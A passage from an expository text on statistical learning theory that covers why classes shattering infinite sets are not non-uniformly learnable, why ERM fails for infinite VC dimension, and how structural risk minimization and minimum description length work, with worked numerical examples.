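A learner can now choose the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and gap bound, a rule called structural risk minimization (SRM). A polynomial that memorizes the sample has empirical error 0, but its class has such a large gap bound that the learner prefers a cubic with moderate empirical error. The learner may also reject a comparator of degree 50 at first, but the comparator's gap bound shrinks as the sample grows, and once the bound is small, the learner competes with it. The number of examples this takes depends on the comparator's class and not on $D$,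 as the definition requires.

Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence only for classes that satisfy a technical condition on the measurability of certain events. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) gives a class of ordinary (Borel) sets with VC dimension 1 and a learner for it that always fits its sample but is not a PAC learner. Blumer and colleagues imposed a condition that rules out such cases. It holds, for example, when every hypothesis is a pointwise limit of hypotheses from one countable subset of the class. For signs of polynomials, the polynomials with rational coefficients give such a subset. The grouping argument does not need the condition.

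### Finite sets, formulas and programs

The hypotheses that label finitely many real numbers 1 and all others 0 form an uncountable class. Let $\mathcal F_k$ contain those that label at most $k$ points 1. It shatters any $k$ points, since every subset of them has at most $k$ members, but it does not shatter $k+1$ points, since it cannot label them all 1. So $\mathcal F_k$ has VC dimension $k$, and the whole class, which is the union of the $\mathcal F_k$, is non-uniformly learnable. It is not PAC learnable, because it shatters every finite set.

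Unions of intervals and convex polygons work in the same way, grouped by the number of intervals or edges.

Every countable class is non-uniformly learnable because it is a countable union of single-hypothesis classes. Each of these has VC dimension 0, since one hypothesis cannot give the same point both labels. The class of Boolean formulas and the class of labelling rules computable by programs in a fixed language are both countable, since each formula or program is a finite string over a finite alphabet.

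The computable rules on the whole numbers include every rule that a program can compute. They shatter every finite set, because a program can contain a table of any finite labelling. The theorem guarantees a learner for this class, but not one that a computer could run, because it defines a learner only as a function from samples to hypotheses. A natural way to compute that function would be to search through the programs that give an answer on every input, but no program can reliably identify them.

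Dividing a class into countably many VC classes proves that it is non-uniformly learnable. Failing to find such a division does not prove that the class is unlearnable, because a less obvious one might work. An impossibility proof has to rule out every possible division.

### Classes that shatter an infinite set

A class shatters a set if it can produce every possible labelling of it. The signs of polynomials and the indicators of finite sets both shatter sets of every finite size, but neither class shatters an infinite set. A polynomial changes sign finitely often, so its sign cannot alternate forever along the points 1, 2, 3 and so on. The indicator of a finite set cannot assign the label 1 to infinitely many points.

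A class $\mathcal H$ that shatters an infinite set $K$ is not a countable union of VC classes. The proof is a diagonal argument, which *Understanding Machine Learning* sets as an exercise. Suppose that $\mathcal H$ is the union of classes $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$ with finite VC dimensions $d_1,d_2,\dots$.

1. Choose disjoint finite blocks $K_1,K_2,\dots$ inside $K$, where $K_n$ has $d_n+1$ points. There is always room for another block, because $K$ is infinite and the earlier blocks are finite.
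2. The class $\mathcal H_n$ cannot shatter $K_n$, which is one point too large. So there is a labelling $f_n$ of $K_n$ that no hypothesis in $\mathcal H_n$ produces.
3. The blocks do not overlap, so the labellings $f_1,f_2,\dots$ combine into a single labelling of their union. Because $\mathcal H$ shatters $K$, some $h\in\mathcal H$ agrees with all of them.
4. This $h$ is not in $\mathcal H_1$, because it agrees with $f_1$ on $K_1$. It is not in $\mathcal H_2$, because it agrees with $f_2$ on $K_2$, and so on. It lies in none of the classes, although their union was supposed to be $\mathcal H$.

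Suppose we group all labellings of the whole numbers by how often the label changes from one number to the next. The class with at most $n$ changes has VC dimension $n+1$, so the $n$th block has $n+2$ points. The first three blocks are 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 12. An alternating labelling of the $n$th block needs $n+1$ changes. The hypothesis that labels odd numbers 1 and even numbers 0 alternates on every block, so it is in none of the classes.

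It follows that the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not non-uniformly learnable. The same is true of the class of measurable functions on the real line, since every labelling of the whole numbers extends to a measurable function.

For any given learner $A$ on the whole numbers, the argument also gives a specific hypothesis that $A$ fails to learn. Let the $n$th block run from $n^2$ to $(n+1)^2-1$, so the blocks are 1 to 3, 4 to 8, 9 to 15 and so on. The $n$th block has $2n+1$ points, so $n$ examples leave more than half of them unseen. By the averaging argument, some labelling of the block gives $A$ an expected error above $\frac14$ when it receives $n$ examples drawn uniformly from the block. Combine these labellings into one hypothesis $h$. For every $n$, $h$ makes no errors on the uniform distribution over the $n$th block, while $A$ has expected error above $\frac14$ after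 $n$ examples. No sample size is therefore enough for $A$ to compete with $h$ at $\varepsilon=\frac18$ and $\delta=\frac17$.

This is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem for PAC learning, where the bad target may change with the sample size. Here a single target defeats $A$ at every sample size, and only the distribution moves from block to block. Against a learner that memorizes its sample and outputs 0 elsewhere, even the constant hypothesis 1 is such a target. If the instances are uniform on $2m$ points, the learner's error after $m$ examples is about 61%, whether $m$ is a thousand or a million. Another learner could always return the constant 1 and make no errors on this target. Each target is easy for some learner, so the theorem excludes only a learner that handles all of them.

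Some much smaller classes also fail. The signs of $\sin(\omega x)$, which have only one parameter, shatter the infinite set of points $x_i=\pi\cdot10^i$ for $i=1,2,\dots$. For any sequence of labels, let $\omega$ be the number between 0 and 1 whose $i$th decimal digit is 2 if the $i$th label is $+$ and 1 if it is $-$. For the labels $+,-,-,+,\dots$ this gives $\omega=0.2112\dots$, and the products $\omega x_i$ are $2.112\dots$, $21.12\dots$, $211.2\dots$ and $2112.\dots$ times $\pi$. The sine is positive when the whole part of the multiple is even and negative when it is odd. The last digit of the whole part is the $i$th digit of $\omega$, so every point gets the correct label. Because the class shatters an infinite set, it is not non-uniformly learnable on the real line, although the class of signs of polynomials is, even with no limit on the number of parameters.

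The sine class becomes non-uniformly learnable if the instances are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1. On that interval, a sine with $|\omega|\le n$ changes sign at most about $n/\pi$ times, so the hypotheses with $|\omega|\le n$ have finite VC dimension. The full class is the union of these groups over all positive integers $n$, and a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension is non-uniformly learnable.

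The class of convex sets in the plane is not non-uniformly learnable either, although the class of convex polygons with any number of edges is. For any infinite set of points on a circle, the convex hull of each subset contains none of the other points, so the convex sets shatter the whole set. Convex polygons cannot shatter it because each has only finitely many edges.

A class that shatters an infinite set is not non-uniformly learnable, but a class can also fail to be non-uniformly learnable without shattering one. One example is a class in which the labels on each block of points determine which block comes next. The first block has one point, and each of its two labellings leads to a different second block of two points. Each of the four labellings of a second block leads to a different third block of three points, and so on. Each hypothesis follows one infinite path, giving each block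 on it the labelling that leads to the next, and labels every point off the path 0.

This class shatters no infinite set, because it cannot shatter two points from different blocks. If neither block can lead to the other, no hypothesis labels both points 1. If one leads to the other, the second point can have label 1 only when the first has the label that leads there. The diagonal argument still works. We follow a path until it reaches a block with more than $d_1$ points, give that block a labelling that $\mathcal H_1$ does not produce, go on to a block with more than $d_2$ points, and so on. The path defines a hypothesis in the class that belongs to none of the $\mathcal H_n$.

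### Why ERM fails on the whole class

Every countable union of VC classes has a non-uniform learner. If the union has infinite VC dimension, ERM over the whole union is not such a learner, since ERM is not a non-uniform learner for any class of infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg proves.

The realizable setting does not show this clearly, because ERM can succeed there if it happens to break ties well. For example, returning the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the sample is a form of ERM, since that polynomial has empirical error 0. Memorizing can also work. Suppose the target is the indicator of $k$ points and the learner labels 1 exactly the points it has seen with label 1. This fits the sample, so it is ERM over the indicators of finite sets. A target point of probability $p$ contributes to the error only if a sample of $m$ examples misses it, so it adds $p(1-p)^m\le\frac1{em}$ to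 the expected error. The expected error is therefore at most $\frac k{em}$ for every distribution. By Markov's inequality, $\frac k{e\varepsilon\delta}$ examples are enough, or 368 for a target of ten points at $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$.

Noisy labels make the method of breaking ties irrelevant. Let $\mathcal H$ have infinite VC dimension, and fix any comparator $h^\circ$ in $\mathcal H$ and any sample size $m$. Sterkenburg's proof takes a set $C$ of $2m$ points that $\mathcal H$ shatters and lets $D$ pick instances uniformly from $C$. The label of $x$ is $h^\circ(x)$ with probability $\frac23$ and the opposite with probability $\frac13$. The comparator's true error is $\frac13$, which is the lowest possible. ERM does worse, for the following reasons:

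- *Many instances appear only once.* On average, more than 60% of the examples have an instance that appears nowhere else in the sample. It follows from Markov's inequality that with probability above $\frac15$ at least half of them do.
- *Many of these have the wrong label.* Each one has the label opposite to $h^\circ$ with probability $\frac13$. With probability at least $\frac19$, at least a quarter of them do.
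- *ERM reproduces the wrong labels.* Because $\mathcal H$ shatters $C$, some hypothesis gives every sampled point its most frequent label in the sample. Any hypothesis that departs from this has a higher empirical error, so ERM must copy the label of every instance that appears once.
- *Each copied mistake costs something.* On a point with a wrong label, ERM's output errs with probability $\frac23$ and the comparator with probability $\frac13$. The point has probability $\frac1{2m}$, so it adds $\frac1{6m}$ to the difference between their true errors. On no point does ERM do better than $h^\circ$.

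So with probability above $\frac15\cdot\frac19=\frac1{45}$ there are at least $\frac m8$ copied mistakes, and ERM's true error exceeds the comparator's by at least $\frac m8\cdot\frac1{6m}=\frac1{48}$. This holds for every $m$, so no sample size is large enough for ERM to compete with $h^\circ$ when $\varepsilon<\frac1{48}$ and $\delta\le\frac1{45}$. Since $h^\circ$ was arbitrary, ERM fails to compete even with the simplest hypothesis in the class, such as the constant 1 in the class of signs of all polynomials.

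The probability $\frac1{45}$ is very conservative. With 1,000 examples from 2,000 points, the expected number of copied mistakes is about 202, above the 125 needed for the bound. Replacing one example changes the count by at most 2, so McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how likely such a count is to fall far from its mean, shows that the chance of fewer than 125 copied mistakes is below 6%.

The memorizing learner for finite sets illustrates the failure. Suppose it labels a point 1 if most of that point's labels in the sample are 1, and labels everything else 0, which is still ERM. If every label is 1 with probability $\frac13$, the best hypothesis is the empty set, with true error 33.3%. After 1,000 examples from 2,000 equally likely points, the learner's expected true error is about 37.1%. As the sample grows with the distribution fixed, the majority votes become reliable and the error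 approaches 33.3%. But with a million examples from two million equally likely points, the expected error is again about 37.1%.

The proof applies to any learner whose empirical error is never above the lowest in $\mathcal H$, even if it returns hypotheses from outside the class. So when the VC dimension is infinite, a non-uniform learner must sometimes return a hypothesis that fits the sample less well than some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$.

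## Structural risk minimization and its sample size

Structural risk minimization (SRM) accepts a worse fit when a better one would require too complex a class. It goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 Russian-language book on pattern recognition. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes a two-step procedure for a nested sequence of classes. The procedure finds the lowest empirical error within each class, then chooses the class with the lowest "guaranteed risk", which is the empirical error plus a bound on how far the true error may lie above it. The version in *Nonuniform Learnability*, a chapter of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook, allows infinitely many classes and gives each one a weight.

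### One bound for all classes

The learner starts with VC classes $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$ whose union is $\mathcal H$, and with weights $w(n)\ge0$ that sum to at most 1. Both must be in place before the data arrive. The weights express a preference among the classes, and many choices work. The calculations here use

$$w(n)=\frac{6}{\pi^2n^2},$$

which sums to exactly 1 because $\sum 1/n^2=\pi^2/6$. The first class has weight 0.61, the second 0.15 and the fiftieth 0.00024.

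Let $\varepsilon_n(m,\delta)$ be the smallest gap between empirical and true error that uniform convergence guarantees for $\mathcal H_n$ with $m$ examples and failure probability $\delta$. In other words, it is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $m^{\mathrm{UC}}_{\mathcal H_n}(\varepsilon,\delta)\le m$. Now replace the earlier failure probabilities $\delta/2^n$ with $w(n)\delta$. These also sum to at most $\delta$, so by the same union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

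$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon_n\big(m,w(n)\delta\big)\quad\text{for every }n\text{ and every }h\in\mathcal H_n.$$

This is weaker than uniform convergence for $\mathcal H$, because the permitted gap depends on the class. By the quantitative form of the fundamental theorem, the gap is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal H_n)+\ln\frac1{w(n)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}}.$$

A class with weight 0.001 pays $\ln1000\approx6.9$, about as much as seven extra units of VC dimension.

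### How SRM picks a degree

If a hypothesis belongs to several classes, let $n(h)$ be the first of them. SRM returns a hypothesis that minimizes

$$L_S(h)+\varepsilon_{n(h)}\big(m,w(n(h))\delta\big).$$

For signs of polynomials, let $\mathcal H_n$ again contain the polynomials of degree at most $n$, with VC dimension $n+1$. The list starts at $n=1$, since $\mathcal H_1$ already contains the constants. With every constant factor set to 1, the penalty for degree $n$ is

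$$\sqrt{\frac{(n+1)+\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6}+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}}.$$

Real constants are larger, so the numbers below illustrate how the rule works and are not valid guarantees.

Suppose we have 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The empirical errors in the table are invented, but they are typical of labels that follow a polynomial of degree 5, with about 10% flipped at random. Each row gives the lowest empirical error achievable at that degree.

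| Degree | Empirical error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.074 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.089 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.106 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.113 | **0.219** |
| 6 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.138 | 0.239 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.175 | 0.266 |
| 50 | 0.074 | 0.250 | 0.324 |

SRM picks degree 5 because, at higher degrees, the extra sign changes fit only a few more flipped labels at a time, and the penalty grows faster than the empirical error falls.

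SRM has to search only finitely many of the infinitely many degrees. Sutherland's *Nonuniform Learning* (2024) writes SRM as a loop that runs ERM on one class after another, keeps the lowest sum of empirical error and penalty so far, and stops when the penalty of every remaining class exceeds that sum. In the example, the penalty alone is above 0.219 from degree 37 on, so the loop stops after degree 36. The loop stops for any choice of weights because, as Sterkenburg points out, weights with a finite sum must go to zero, and their logarithmic penalties then grow without bound.

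The choice also depends on the sample size. Suppose there are only 100 examples, and degrees 1, 3 and 5 have empirical errors of 20%, 15% and 11%. The penalties are now about three times as large, and the sums are 0.434, 0.461 and 0.467. SRM picks degree 1 although degree 5 fits much better, because making nine fewer mistakes on 100 examples does not offset the larger penalty for degree 5.

### A computable bound on the result

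The weighted bound covers every hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ at once, so it covers the one that SRM returns, even though that choice depended on the sample. If $\hat n$ is the class of the returned hypothesis $A(S)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(A(S))\le L_S(A(S))+\varepsilon_{\hat n}\big(m,w(\hat n)\delta\big).$$

Every term on the right is known after training, and in the table the bound is 0.219. Without the weight, the penalty for degree 5 would be 0.095 and the bound 0.201, but this bound would be valid only if the learner had chosen degree 5 before seeing the data. Choosing the degree afterwards raises the bound by 0.018.

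To get a bound with explicit constants, we can use the formula that Vapnik gives for a class of VC dimension $d$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\big(\ln\frac{2m}d+1\big)+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}}.$$

Replacing $\delta$ with $w(5)\delta$ raises the penalty for degree 5 to 0.218, almost twice the value in the table. SRM still picks degree 5, but the bound on its true error is now 0.324. The true error in such an example would be close to 0.11.

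### Competing with every comparator

The second guarantee compares SRM with hypotheses it did not return. Write $\mathrm{pen}(h)$ for $\varepsilon_{n(h)}(m,w(n(h))\delta)$. Whenever the weighted bound holds, every comparator $h\in\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}L_D(A(S))&\le L_S(A(S))+\mathrm{pen}(A(S))&&\text{(weighted bound)}\\&\le L_S(h)+\mathrm{pen}(h)&&\text{(SRM minimizes this sum)}\\&\le L_D(h)+2\,\mathrm{pen}(h)&&\text{(weighted bound).}\end{aligned}$$

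The argument is the one for ERM, except that the penalty on the last line belongs to the comparator's class. The penalty of the class that SRM actually chose has disappeared. Since the inequality holds for all comparators together,

$$L_D(A(S))\le\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[L_D(h)+2\,\mathrm{pen}(h)\big].$$

This is an oracle inequality. SRM does at least as well as the bound for the hypothesis that minimizes the right-hand side, even though that hypothesis depends on $D$, which the learner does not know.

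Take again the labels that alternate on ever shorter pieces of the interval from 0 to 1, with 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and constants set to 1. If the instances are uniform, the best polynomial of degree $n$ has true error $2^{-n}/3$. The bound is then smallest at degree 6, where the comparator's error is 0.5% and twice the penalty is 7.5%, for a total of 8.0%. If instead each of the first 100 pieces has probability 1%, the bound is smallest at degree 99, where the comparator makes no errors and the bound is twice the penalty, or 21.2%. The learner uses the same classes and weights in both cases and does not need to know which case applies.

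To obtain a sample size, we require that $2\,\mathrm{pen}(h)\le\varepsilon$. This holds as soon as $m$ is large enough for uniform convergence in the comparator's class with accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ and failure probability $w(n(h))\delta$. Therefore

$$m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)\le m^{\mathrm{UC}}_{\mathcal H_{n(h)}}\big(\varepsilon/2,\;w(n(h))\,\delta\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on $h$ through its class but not on $D$. Apart from one detail about $\delta$, this proves that every countable union of VC classes is non-uniformly learnable.

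### The price of not knowing the class

If we knew in advance that the comparator lies in $\mathcal H_n$, we could run ERM on that class alone, with $m^{\mathrm{UC}}_{\mathcal H_n}(\varepsilon/2,\delta)$ examples. SRM needs more examples only because it allows $\mathcal H_n$ a failure probability of $w(n)\delta$ instead of $\delta$.

Suppose that the uniform-convergence sample size is $C(d_n+\ln\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $d_n$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H_n$ and $C$ is a constant. For $w(n)=6/(\pi^2n^2)$, the difference between the two sample sizes is

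$$\frac{4C}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{w(n)}=\frac{4C}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6}=\frac{8C}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\pi n}{\sqrt6}\le\frac{8C\ln(2n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The 4 comes from halving $\varepsilon$, and the factor of 2 comes from the square in $n^2$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the last expression with the same constant. Their $\ln(2n)$ is a slight overestimate, since $\pi/\sqrt6\approx1.28$. They also treat the uniform-convergence sample size as exactly equal to the formula, although the fundamental theorem gives it only up to constants. The calculation therefore compares two upper bounds, and it does not show whether any learner could avoid the extra $\log n$.

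For polynomials with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, the sample sizes are:

| Comparator's degree | VC dimension | Class known (ERM) | Class unknown (SRM) | Extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3,599 | 5,085 | 1,486 |
| 50 | 51 | 21,599 | 24,927 | 3,328 |

Not knowing the class raises the number of examples required by 41% for degree 5 and by 15% for degree 50. The percentage keeps falling because the VC dimension grows in proportion to the degree, while the number of extra examples grows only with the logarithm of the degree. Each doubling of the degree adds about 555 to the number of extra examples.

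The right class is usually unknown, so the more realistic alternative is to guess a cap on the degree. If a cautious user picks $\mathcal H_{50}$, ERM has a guarantee only once it has 21,599 examples, even if the best comparator has degree 5. SRM competes with that comparator after 5,085 examples. If the best comparator has degree 60, ERM on $\mathcal H_{50}$ may never match it, even with unlimited data, while SRM eventually does.

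### A sharper inequality, and a rule without δ

The factor 2 in front of the penalty is wasteful. The last step of the proof applies the weighted bound to the comparator, but the comparator is a single hypothesis that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough for it. Sutherland uses this to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$,

$$L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+\mathrm{pen}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2m}}.$$

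This holds for one comparator at a time, which is all the definition of non-uniform learnability requires. With $\delta=\delta'=0.025$ and the constant in the penalty still 1, the required sample falls to 2,520 examples for degree 5 and 8,642 for degree 50. For ERM on the known class, it falls to 1,999 and 7,663 for the same reason. Not knowing the class therefore adds 521 and 979 examples.

There is also a version for the expected true error, with every constant explicit. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, show that a form of SRM has an expected true error that exceeds the lowest error in $\mathcal H_n$ by at most

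$$\sqrt{\frac{d_n\ln(2m)+\ln4}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac1m},$$

for every $n$. To bring this below 0.1 takes about 11,300 examples for degree 5 and 81,600 for degree 50, several times as many as in the calculation with constants set to 1. They conclude that knowing the right class in advance would improve such a bound by at most order $\sqrt{\log n/m}$, which for $n=50$ and 10,000 examples is about 0.02.

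That statement concerns error at a fixed sample size, and converting it to a number of examples gives a less favourable result than the table above. This bound puts $\ln n$ under its own square root, and requiring $\sqrt{a/m}+\sqrt{b/m}\le\varepsilon$ gives $m\ge(a+b+2\sqrt{ab})/\varepsilon^2$, where the cross term mixes the VC dimension and $\ln n$. For degree 50, dropping the $\ln n$ term reduces the requirement by about 16,400 examples. The number of extra examples is of order $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ only if the weight and the VC dimension stay under the same root.

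The detail about $\delta$ is that SRM, as defined above, takes $\delta$ as an input. The definition of non-uniform learnability asks for one learner that works for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Sutherland, who finds it odd for an algorithm to depend on a quantity that belongs to its analysis, removes it with the inequality $\sqrt{a+b}\le\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. With constants set to 1, it gives

$$\mathrm{pen}(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{d_{n(h)}+\ln\frac1{w(n(h))}}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

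The second term is the same for every hypothesis, so the learner can drop it and minimize the empirical error plus the first term. The oracle inequality still holds, with the looser penalty, for every $\delta$ at once. The looser penalty requires more examples, about 9,400 for degree 5 instead of 5,085 if we keep the factor 2, but the order of growth does not change.

### When the penalty is too large

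The guarantees hold for any valid penalty, but a penalty that is too large loosens the bound and also biases SRM's choice toward hypotheses that are too simple. Sutherland objects that the algorithm's quality then depends on how good its users are at theoretical analysis.

In the polynomial problem, for instance, suppose there are 500 examples and the empirical errors for degrees 1, 3 and 5 are again 0.204, 0.148 and 0.106. With the penalty's constants set to 1, SRM picks degree 5. With Vapnik's explicit formula, the sums of empirical error and penalty are 0.393, 0.400 and 0.401, so SRM picks degree 1. The degree-1 polynomial has a true error of about 20%, while a polynomial of degree 5 could reach about 10%. The oracle inequality still holds, because its guarantee is very weak at this sample size. With 1,000 examples, SRM picks degree 5 under both penalties.

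A penalty that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ is also larger than necessary when the labels have no noise. For a target of degree 5 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sample-size formula for SRM gives about 508,000 examples even with constants set to 1, while the bound of Blumer and colleagues for the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the sample gives 49,653 with its actual constants. Vapnik partly fixes this with a penalty that depends on the empirical error. When that error is 0, the penalty is proportional to the square of the usual one, so it shrinks roughly like $1/m$.

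Both penalties must hold for the worst distribution, and *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) criticizes SRM partly for this. A learner can often do better with a penalty computed from the sample, or with a validation set.

In practice, people have mostly used SRM to justify penalizing complexity, and have set the strength of the penalty by other means. Sutherland, for example, groups linear classifiers by the length of their weight vector, with a limit that doubles from each class to the next. A vector of length $\|v\|$ then belongs to a class whose number is about $\log_2\|v\|$, so the logarithm of that number is almost constant. The SRM objective is then approximately the average loss on the sample plus a multiple of $\|v\|/\sqrt m$, which is close to standard regularized logistic regression.

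Vapnik reports results of this kind for a neural network that reads handwritten and printed digits from US mail, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. Minimizing the training loss alone gave a test error of 5.1%. A form of weight decay, which penalizes long weight vectors, gave 4.1%, or about 20 fewer errors, and smoothing the input images gave 3.95%. A variant of SRM that fits a separate rule near each new input did best, with 3.3%. These results support limiting complexity, but they do not test the bounds, because Vapnik gives no value of the guaranteed risk for any of the networks.

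### Consistency and rates

As the sample grows with $D$ fixed, the penalty of each fixed comparator in the oracle inequality goes to zero, so the true error of SRM converges to the infimum of the true errors in $\mathcal H$. For signs of polynomials, that infimum is the lowest error that any predictor on the real line can achieve. This is because a finite union of intervals can approximate any measurable set as closely as we like under any distribution, and a polynomial can change sign at the ends of the intervals.

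This result gives no rate of convergence, because the comparators that come close to the infimum may have very high degrees. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger supplied rates in *Concept Learning Using Complexity Regularization* (1996), which calls SRM complexity regularization. They proved that for large nonparametric sets of distributions, the error of SRM falls to the lowest achievable error at the rate $O(\sqrt{\log m/m})$. The simplest case is a distribution whose best possible predictor belongs to one of the classes, so that predictor can serve as the comparator and its class stays the same as $m$ grows. When the best predictor makes no errors and belongs to a known family, they obtained the faster rate $O(\log m/m)$ for many families, including some of infinite VC dimension.

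The constants in these rates depend on the class that contains the best predictor. The rate has the same form for a predictor in $\mathcal H_{50}$ as for one in $\mathcal H_5$, but the error takes more samples to become small. When the VC dimensions of the classes are unbounded, no single constant works for all of them, because it would make the union PAC learnable even though the union has infinite VC dimension.

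## How weights, descriptions and groupings encode prior knowledge

SRM takes a list of classes and a weight for each class, both chosen before seeing the data. These choices determine how many examples each comparator needs, so we can use them to encode what we know or guess about the problem. In the simplest case, each class contains a single hypothesis.

### One weight per hypothesis

Suppose that $\mathcal H$ is countable, and give each hypothesis its own weight $w(h)$, with all weights summing to at most 1. The gap in SRM's weighted bound then comes directly from Hoeffding's inequality, by setting $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $w(h)\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

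$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{w(h)}+\ln\frac2\delta}{2m}}\quad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H.$$

No VC dimension appears, because a class with one hypothesis has VC dimension 0, and every constant is explicit.

If $\mathcal H$ has $N$ hypotheses and each has weight $1/N$, all penalties are equal and SRM reduces to ERM. Unequal weights lower the penalties of some hypotheses and raise those of others, but the increases are small because the penalty depends on the weight only through its logarithm. For example, with a million hypotheses, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, equal weights make every penalty 0.094. If one hypothesis instead gets half of the total weight and the rest share the other half equally, that hypothesis's penalty drops to 0.047, while the other penalties rise only to 0.095.

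The weights resemble a Bayesian prior, but they need not reflect how probable anyone thinks each hypothesis is. The bound holds for any weights, and a poor choice only gives large penalties to hypotheses that turn out to be good.

### Weights from descriptions

An infinite class needs a rule for assigning weights, and a popular one uses description length. A description language gives each hypothesis $h$ a binary string of length $|h|$. The language is prefix-free if no description is the beginning of another, as with the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. Computer programs are prefix-free if each one ends with a marker that appears nowhere else.

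Kraft's inequality states that in a prefix-free language

$$\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}2^{-|h|}\le1.$$

To prove it, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, write down 0 or 1 each time, and stop when the string is a complete description or when no description begins with it. The process ends at the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-|h|}$, because exactly those tosses have to come up and no shorter description can end the process first. It can end at only one description, so the probabilities sum to at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\frac18=1$. For the strings 0, 1, 00 and 01, which are not prefix-free, it is 1.5.

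We can therefore use $w(h)=2^{-|h|}$ as the weight, and the penalty becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln\frac2\delta}{2m}}.$$

SRM with this penalty is the minimum description length (MDL) rule. A program of 125 characters, at 8 bits each, is a 1,000-bit hypothesis. With $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 examples, its penalty is $\sqrt{(693.1+3.7)/200{,}000}\approx0.059$. Replacing $\ln2$ with 1 makes the formula simpler but looser, and raises the penalty to about 0.07.

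Conversely, for any weights that sum to at most 1, there is a prefix-free language in which $|h|$ is $\log_2\frac1{w(h)}$ rounded up, so choosing a language is almost the same as choosing weights.

By the sharper oracle inequality from SRM, the MDL rule competes with a comparator $h$ up to its penalty plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2m)}$. For a 1,000-bit comparator at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a total failure probability of 0.05, that takes about 40,000 examples, and each further bit adds about 37. (The lecture slides by Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, leave out the second term, but the proof needs it, because the comparator's empirical error may exceed its true error.)

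Shalev-Shwartz applies the rule to the class of all Python programs. That class has infinite VC dimension, but a program that stores a sample's labels in a table is long. Suppose a sample has 100,000 distinct instances labelled by coin tosses. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible labellings has a program shorter than 99,990 bits, because there are too few such programs. A program that fits the sample perfectly therefore almost always has a penalty of at least 0.58. A 100-bit program that always outputs 0 has an empirical error of about 0.5 and a penalty of 0.02, so the rule chooses it over the table.

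### Any hypothesis can have a short description

*Understanding Machine Learning* presents the MDL rule as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The usual objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. Given any prefix-free language and any hypothesis $h_0$, we can put a 1 in front of every existing description and let the string 0 stand for $h_0$. The new language is still prefix-free, but $h_0$ now has a one-bit description and every other description is one bit longer. If the description of $h_0$ was 1,000 bits long before, its penalty at 100,000 examples falls from 0.059 to 0.005, and the bound is equally valid in both languages.

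Restricting the choice of description language to ordinary programming languages helps a little. The length of the shortest program for $h$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, and switching languages changes it by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This bound is the same for every hypothesis, so the effect of switching vanishes as the sample grows, but it can be large at a given sample size. With 100,000 examples, a 10,000-bit interpreter could raise the penalty of a 1,000-bit hypothesis from 0.059 to 0.195.

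The bound does not require short descriptions. Suppose we choose 1,024 programs of a million bits each before seeing any data, and weight them equally. Each has a penalty of 0.007 at 100,000 examples, the same as if the programs were ten bits long. Sterkenburg's 2025 paper on Occam's razor finds this point in a 1978 article by Judea Pearl, who observed that only the number of hypotheses mattered to such results. There are few short descriptions, so a set of them has to be small, but a set of very long descriptions can be just as small. Daniel Herrmann made the same criticism in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

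Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accept the objection. As Sterkenburg points out, they conclude in their textbook that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The theorem requires that the language be chosen before seeing the sample. Sutherland compares this to a website for code golf, a contest to write the shortest program for a task, which by default bans any language written after the contest began.

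### Other ways to group the polynomials

We can also choose how to group hypotheses into classes. We have grouped polynomials by degree, but we could instead group them by their number of nonzero terms, and these classes would also cover all polynomials. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial with $k$ nonzero terms has at most $k-1$ positive roots and at most $k-1$ negative ones, however high its degree. Allowing for a root at 0, its sign changes at most $2k$ times along the line, so the class of polynomials with at most $k$ terms has VC dimension at most $2k+1$.

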